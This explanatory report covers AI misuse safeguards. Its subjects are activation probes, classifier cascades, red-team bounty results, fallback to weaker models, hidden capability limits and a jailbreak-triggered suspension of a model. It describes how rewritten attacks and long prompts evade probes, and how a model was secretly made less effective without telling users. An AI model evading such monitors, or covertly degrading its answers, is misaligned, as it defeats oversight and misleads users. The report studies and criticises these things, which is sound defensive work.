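Running the probe takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

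There was already evidence that such a simple method could work. In 2025 Anthropic had found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being probed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, from the same year, reports results comparable to those of medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the compute. But using a probe to classify an answer while the model is still writing it presents two problems, and the team changed the training to address each.

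**Isolated high scores.** As in the 2025 design, a single odd token could stop a harmless answer. The team therefore trained the probe on the average of the last M scores:

z̄ₜ = (1/M)(zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁), where m = M.

Suppose M = 16, and 15 tokens score −2 while one scores 8. The high score alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average is −1.375, which means about 20%. Harmful passages usually score high for many tokens in a row, so their average is high too. In deployment, the software uses an exponential moving average instead, which gives recent scores more weight and requires storing only one number rather than the last 16.

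As in 2025, each training example has a single label y, but the label now covers the whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges open harmlessly. Suppose two equally common kinds of exchange share the same opening, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

The team's solution was to weight each position by how harmful the probe already considers it:

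L = Σₜ wₜ · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/η) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/η).

L_BCE is the same penalty for wrong predictions as in the 2025 classifiers. The temperature η controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1. If the averaged score is −4 during the opening and 3 in the harmful part, each harmful position counts about 1,100 (e⁷) times as much as each opening position, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the highest scores, which are the most likely to cause a false alarm.

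Both changes reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than the 2025 method, which trained the classifier on the highest score so far. About 1.4% of the attacks in the team's test data succeeded when the classifier used the activations of every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

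The test data were about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about CBRN weapons. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At that setting, the probe beat the cascade's first-stage classifier and nearly matched its second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no extra compute. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the second-stage classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier shared fewer mistakes. The team chose the weights for each average on the same data it used to measure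 the results, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. For the probe and the second-stage classifier, though, equal weights did almost as well.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange while the model is answering. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

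If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, and a system with a threshold of 0 would let the answer continue. If the probe's score were 4, the combined score would be 0.85 and the system would stop the answer. So a low classifier score can outweigh a mildly high probe score, but it is less likely to outweigh a very high one.

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the system needs about 5.5% of the compute required to run the second stage on everything, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. This is about an eightfold reduction, which matches the figure the team reported.

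The system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. In 10 million exchanges, the probe would flag about 550,000 for the second stage, and the system would refuse about 5,000 of them, or roughly one in 110. If Anthropic had used the probe alone at that threshold, it would have refused all 550,000.

### Results from the testers

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version of the system and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The team counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows computing use relative to the older design.

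| System | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
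| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large and fairly easy to verify from the share of traffic that reaches each stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper, estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is harder to establish because the counts are so small. If testers find serious vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate, they would have found about four on average in 226,000 queries had the exchange classifier been as weak as the older design, with about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The evidence for the cascade is stronger, because at the older rate testers would have found about 11 on average, with only about a 5% chance of finding five or fewer.

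There is much less evidence that adding the probe made the cascade more secure. Even if the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would have about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Still, the final system did no worse at one-eighth of the cost, which is impressive.

The tests also differed in several ways:

- The systems guarded three different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier tests found that the classifiers determined most of the system's security.
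- For the cascade and the final system, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with the marking criteria, as practice material.
- It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted the money towards attacks that answered more questions. This should have encouraged stronger attacks, but it gave testers less reason to report weaker ones.
- Testers no longer had to spend credits on queries. They may have sent more queries per serious attempt, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries without making the system any safer.

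The evidence on how long attacks took is similarly mixed. Four of the 13 methods that worked on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No tester in the bounty programme got all eight answers from the cascade or the final system. However, the one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

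According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had missed these weaknesses after 569,000 queries, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system, in about a third as many queries, is encouraging but doesn't show that none exists.

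Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it published for its system in early 2025. But the version of the older design in the table had a rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate ones. Most of the reduction in refusals came before the probe was added, and the probe mainly reduced the compute the system needed.

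### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published the same month, uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are especially hard to tell from legitimate work. The researchers studied only requests, so their results don't show whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. The probes read the activations of a single layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

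Their main finding was that probes trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. The researchers hid harmful requests in prompts full of computer code, and the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. For example, 200 harmful tokens among 900,000 others contribute about 0.02% of it.

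An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. The researchers then used the highest score anywhere in the prompt. This caught nearly all the long attacks but often flagged harmless prompts too, because a million tokens give many chances for a misleadingly high score. One version flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

As a compromise, they selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest of those averages. Anthropic's system similarly smooths the score over recent tokens and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Both systems can flag a short harmful passage in a long conversation, usually without being triggered by a single odd token.

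The table compares three of the probes with two Gemini models prompted to classify the text. The last column combines errors on all the test sets, including several not shown here. It gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
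|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a design that performed about as well as the selected probe. Its best designs also relied on taking the highest scores.

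The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models, so the researchers put it in front of one of them, Gemini. Their cascade accepts the probe's verdict when the score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. In Anthropic's system, a second stage checks everything suspicious before the system refuses, even when the first score is very high.

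A cascade that screened prompts with the probe and sent 8% of them to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, a cascade still did better than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is too large to be due to chance. Flash also worked better as the second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a company's most capable model may not make the best judge.

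Neither method solved the problem of deliberate attacks. The "rewritten attacks" in the table are harmful requests that another model reworded to hide their purpose. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, twice as many as Flash missed. In a cascade, attacks with very low probe scores would never reach Flash. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

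These rates are far higher than the 1.4% for Anthropic's probe, but the comparison means little because the tests differed. Anthropic tested CBRN questions and could stop an answer at any point, while Google tested cyber requests before the model had answered. Anthropic's probe also read all the layers.

The research informed how Google deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, an outside review of both papers, both companies have deployed cascades that start with a probe. OpenAI uses a similar order in its internal monitoring for misaligned models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes first, then a model that reviews the activity, then agents that investigate.

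### What a probe costs to run and maintain

A probe adds very little arithmetic, but the company still has to move the activations to it and wait for its score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this overhead at Reflection AI. They ran the company's Beam model on four graphics processors (GPUs) for 64 simultaneous users and released each token only after the probe had scored it.

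When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but the company then has to pay for five GPUs instead of four, which lowers the output per GPU by about 20%. Both setups cost much less than having another large model read everything.

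Alfano and colleagues also used a more elaborate probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation, and they labelled separate passages instead of whole conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. Part of this lead comes from the probe flagging more passages overall, since it also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The two were almost equal at finding sessions that contained any harm, with the probe catching 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%.

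The probe wrongly flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%), while Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole and the probe had to judge every token as it arrived. Still, the result supports using a text classifier to check a probe's flags before blocking an answer.

Probes also need maintenance when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents information. Fine-tuning can change those representations, and so can quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A company can move a text classifier from one model to another fairly easily, but Anthropic's production probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5, so a new model needs a new probe, and the existing probe needs to be tested again after even a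 minor update.

Training a replacement probe takes little compute or data. Cunningham and colleagues could train several probes at once on freshly computed activations, and a quarter of their training data was enough. The greater risk is that nobody notices a probe needs replacing, because an outdated one keeps producing scores that look normal.

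## Sending risky requests to a weaker model (2026)

After a cascade flags a suspicious request, the company must decide how to handle it. Refusing is the simplest choice but annoys users whose requests were harmless, so OpenAI and later Anthropic began sending some flagged requests to a different model.

### OpenAI's first safety routers

OpenAI's first safety router sent people to a more careful model rather than a weaker one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

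By the end of the month OpenAI was testing a broader version. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time. According to The Decoder, users noticed it only if they asked ChatGPT which model was answering.

Better training soon weakened the case for this router. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update to the default model reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes OpenAI's finding that its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions.

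In early 2026 OpenAI began routing some requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that GPT-5.2 might answer requests that looked like suspicious cybersecurity work. In *Ask HN* (2026), a February post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer says the coding tool suddenly became slower and felt different. The customer turned on the logs and found GPT-5.2 listed there. Around then, OpenAI was adding a notice about the rerouting, starting with a test version of the tool.

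In the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, the developer Vaughan (2026) reports that by April the tool showed users when it switched models. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user passed a verification check or the restriction ended. Vaughan also pointed to dozens of complaints about mistaken flags on ordinary programming. A July post by Vaughan (2026) still lists GPT-5.2 as the fallback for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. If the fallback model stays the same while the main model improves, each mistaken flag causes a larger drop in capability for the user.

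### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products based on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers that passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, as a fallback. It released Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

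The main argument for this design is that anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so an attacker gets no new help when the classifiers send a request to it. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

The argument fails whenever the classifiers miss an attack. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't completely prevent universal jailbreaks. It hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

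Fallback also makes false positives less costly. If Fable's answer is worth v to the user and Opus's answer is worth w, a mistaken refusal costs the user v, while a mistaken fallback costs only

v − w.

If Opus's answer is worth 80% as much as Fable's, Anthropic could flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss. The benefit is smaller on hard problems, where Opus may fail and the user had a good reason to choose Fable.

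Anthropic set the classifiers to flag much more. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that its weapons classifiers would have refused in January's tests, because one session can contain many requests. Still, at a rate of 5%, 10 million sessions would include 500,000 with a fallback. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected mistaken fallbacks to decline.

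The biology filter was especially broad, covering most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because of an exercise on defending against an engineered crop disease. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace scarce expertise, which would also be valuable to someone developing a weapon.

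### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic has since changed some of the original rules. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules, which apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Type of request | At launch | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers most requests | Opus 5 answers a large share of dual-use requests |
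| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which could help train a competing model | Opus 4.8 answers | Anthropic blocks the request, with no fallback |
| Building the most advanced language models | Fable answers, with hidden limits | Opus 5 answers a narrow set of requests |

Opus 5 can't serve as the fallback for every topic because it has its own restrictions. Anthropic sends risky cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The company considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable in biology, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions. The newer Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology and falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use questions.

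The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, saved memories and material from connected services, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing about its subject. For example, if someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5.2 to summarise a folder of research reports, the classifiers may flag a report that describes work on altering a virus.

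After a biology flag, the app runs the request again on Opus 5 in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Opus then stays selected unless the user switches back to Fable. If they do, the classifiers may flag the conversation again because the virology report is still in it. Opus has its own safety checks, so it may also refuse.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, the app pauses when a message is flagged, and they can revise it or send it to a less capable model.

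In the API, by contrast, Anthropic leaves the choice of fallback to the developer. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide published at launch, a blocked request returns a refusal and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The response carries the status code that normally means success, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake the refusal for an answer.

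A developer who wants a fallback has to ask for it in every request. Either Anthropic's servers or the developer's own software can then retry the request on Opus. If the classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Opus can continue from the text already written. Later turns in that conversation go straight to Opus.

When a product runs several agents at once and the classifiers flag one agent's request, only that agent moves to Opus, and the others stay on Fable. The developer has to check which model answered, because records based on the requested model would list Opus's work under Fable. Outside testers have the same problem.

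### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before Fable had written anything. It now charges for these requests if they were blocked for biology, reasoning extraction, or work on advanced language models, but not if they were blocked for cybersecurity. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. This implies that the cybersecurity classifier has a higher false-positive rate, and Anthropic warns users to expect frequent fallbacks in that field.

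The charge probably does little to deter someone searching for a jailbreak. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 blocked prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20. The charge matters more to someone who sends very long prompts or attacks on a large scale. Legitimate biologists also pay when the classifier wrongly flags their work.

If the classifier stops Fable after it has started answering, the user pays Fable's rates for the input and the text already produced, plus Opus's rates for the Opus answer. A model can reuse stored computation from earlier in a conversation at a tenth of the normal input price, but a new model has to process everything again, so Anthropic gives a credit for this added expense. Processing and storing a 100,000-token conversation with Opus 4.8 would ordinarily cost about 63 cents, but under the launch rules the credit reduced this to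 5 cents.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's original restriction on building advanced language models had no visible fallback. The first version of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that Fable 5 would keep answering these requests but that Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The possible methods included:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
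- adding a "steering vector", a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of weights

Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In 10 million requests, that would be about 3,000.

The company restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers might ignore that rule.

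In a later statement, which Willison also reproduces, Anthropic explained why it hid the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, which allowed Anthropic to release Fable sooner and with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, since feedback also helped the participants in Anthropic's 2025 public jailbreak challenge.

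The policy still drew harsh criticism, including from people who usually support AI safety measures. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while holding others back, which would advance the technology and concentrate power.

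In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible biology and cybersecurity filters, even though they were frustrating. But Lambert considered a model misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying its user, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too, instead of a hidden safeguard.

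The critics had the better case on secrecy. A user who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake, a limit of the model's ability or the deliberate weakening. The user also can't report a false positive, although Anthropic relies on such reports to make its classifiers more precise. Users therefore couldn't check Anthropic's estimate that there were very few false positives.

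Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The change did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company also argued that bans on using a model to build its competitors are standard in the industry, and that the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips. Anthropic said most coding and machine-learning work was unaffected.

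Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers from using Windows to build competing software. This objection is harder for Anthropic to answer than the one about secrecy, because a restriction that slows risky AI development also protects the company's lead. Anthropic has kept the restriction but says it covers only a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and the systems that train a model across many computers.

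### Exemptions for verified professionals

Fallback is of limited use to a security researcher who needs the stronger model. OpenAI and Anthropic both vet such researchers and relax some safeguards for those who pass.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. For approved defenders using GPT-5.5, the classifiers are less likely to block work such as analysing malware and checking software patches, but they still block activities such as stealing credentials. The Decoder describes how three levels of access respond to a request for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known software flaw. The public model refuses, and the model for approved defenders writes the code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for the most trusted users, can also run it against a test server. According to OpenAI, the Cyber version is less restricted than the standard model but no smarter.

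From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals at the highest level to use a phishing-resistant login method. OpenAI says the programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red.

Anthropic's exemptions apply to one field at a time. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for their own research. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes restrictions on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not on Opus 5.5. Anthropic also considers "trust signals" when deciding what to block on Opus 5 and 5.5, so two customers may get different results from the same request.

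Biologists without an exemption are in a difficult position. Anthropic's own help page advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Keeping data to find wider patterns

Weak signs of misuse, like repeated flags, can reveal a pattern on a single account. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of the requests in an attack contain a weak sign. Among 200 requests, a reviewer would expect about two weak signs from an ordinary user and 20 from an attacker.

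The pattern is harder to see if the attacker uses 20 accounts with ten requests each. About 65% of those accounts would show at least one weak sign, but so would nearly 10% of ordinary accounts with the same number of requests. The company would have to connect the accounts, which it can do only if somebody has kept the data.

Many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy that began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requires at least 30 days of storage by default. The change did not affect ordinary consumer accounts, whose data Anthropic already kept.

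Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the privacy protections. Staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It doesn't use the data to train new models.

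These protections did not satisfy many banks, hospitals and law firms, some of which could not let another company store confidential material at all. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the policy also led Microsoft to restrict its internal use of the models.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it encrypted while the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined warning but not the prompts or answers behind it.

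Anthropic announced a similar system on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, and it let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until the system was ready. Kovacs (2026) reported the start of a public beta on November 24 in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen login details. They can also detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

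When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to check its own records to see what happened. Staff at Anthropic and at the cloud provider can't read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

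It is too early to judge how well this works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, an attempt at distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That is a mildly encouraging sign for the safeguards around Fable, but the report includes only selected cases that Anthropic detected. Fable 5 was also new, and a US export-control order had interrupted access to it three days after launch.

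Sending the warnings to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials or a runaway agent. An employer may also find it easier than Anthropic would to identify an employee who misuses the model. This offers much less protection if the organisation is responsible for the misuse, because the people who receive the warning may be the ones who caused it. Anthropic therefore has to be careful about which organisations it accepts.

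## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and where to set the threshold (June to August 2026)

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. Over the next two months Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier stricter and its biology classifier more lenient. In both cases it had to decide how many harmless requests to block to stop harmful ones.

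### From the Amazon report to the return of Fable

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while stress-testing the new model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern.

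The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, were offline.

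The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was novel because Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and had advised companies for years that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore left the legal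 question open.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to watch for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use it found. It also promised officials earlier access to some new models and their safeguards for testing before release.

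### How serious was the bypass?

With the bypass, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of the other models the company tested found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) had already argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

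Most of the government's reasoning reached the public through officials' remarks to reporters, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. Officials objected to the company's response as much as to the bypass. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one official accused the company of "recklessness". The White House described export controls as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

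An official also told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Much of the disagreement arose because the official was judging the model behind the filter, while Anthropic was judging the answers that came through it.

The bypass was probably not the only cause of the suspension. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. By then Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

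Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the model had given the kind of help defenders need. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

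Others thought the government had a good reason to intervene, or at least an excuse. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if Fable's safeguards are easy to get around, the risks could be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn (2026) quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought Anthropic had given the government its justification by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

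Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report were not dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what else the same technique, or a different one, could have extracted. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, and Anthropic published comparisons only for Amazon's. SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute had also got past some of the launch safeguards in about two days, though without completing a long attack.

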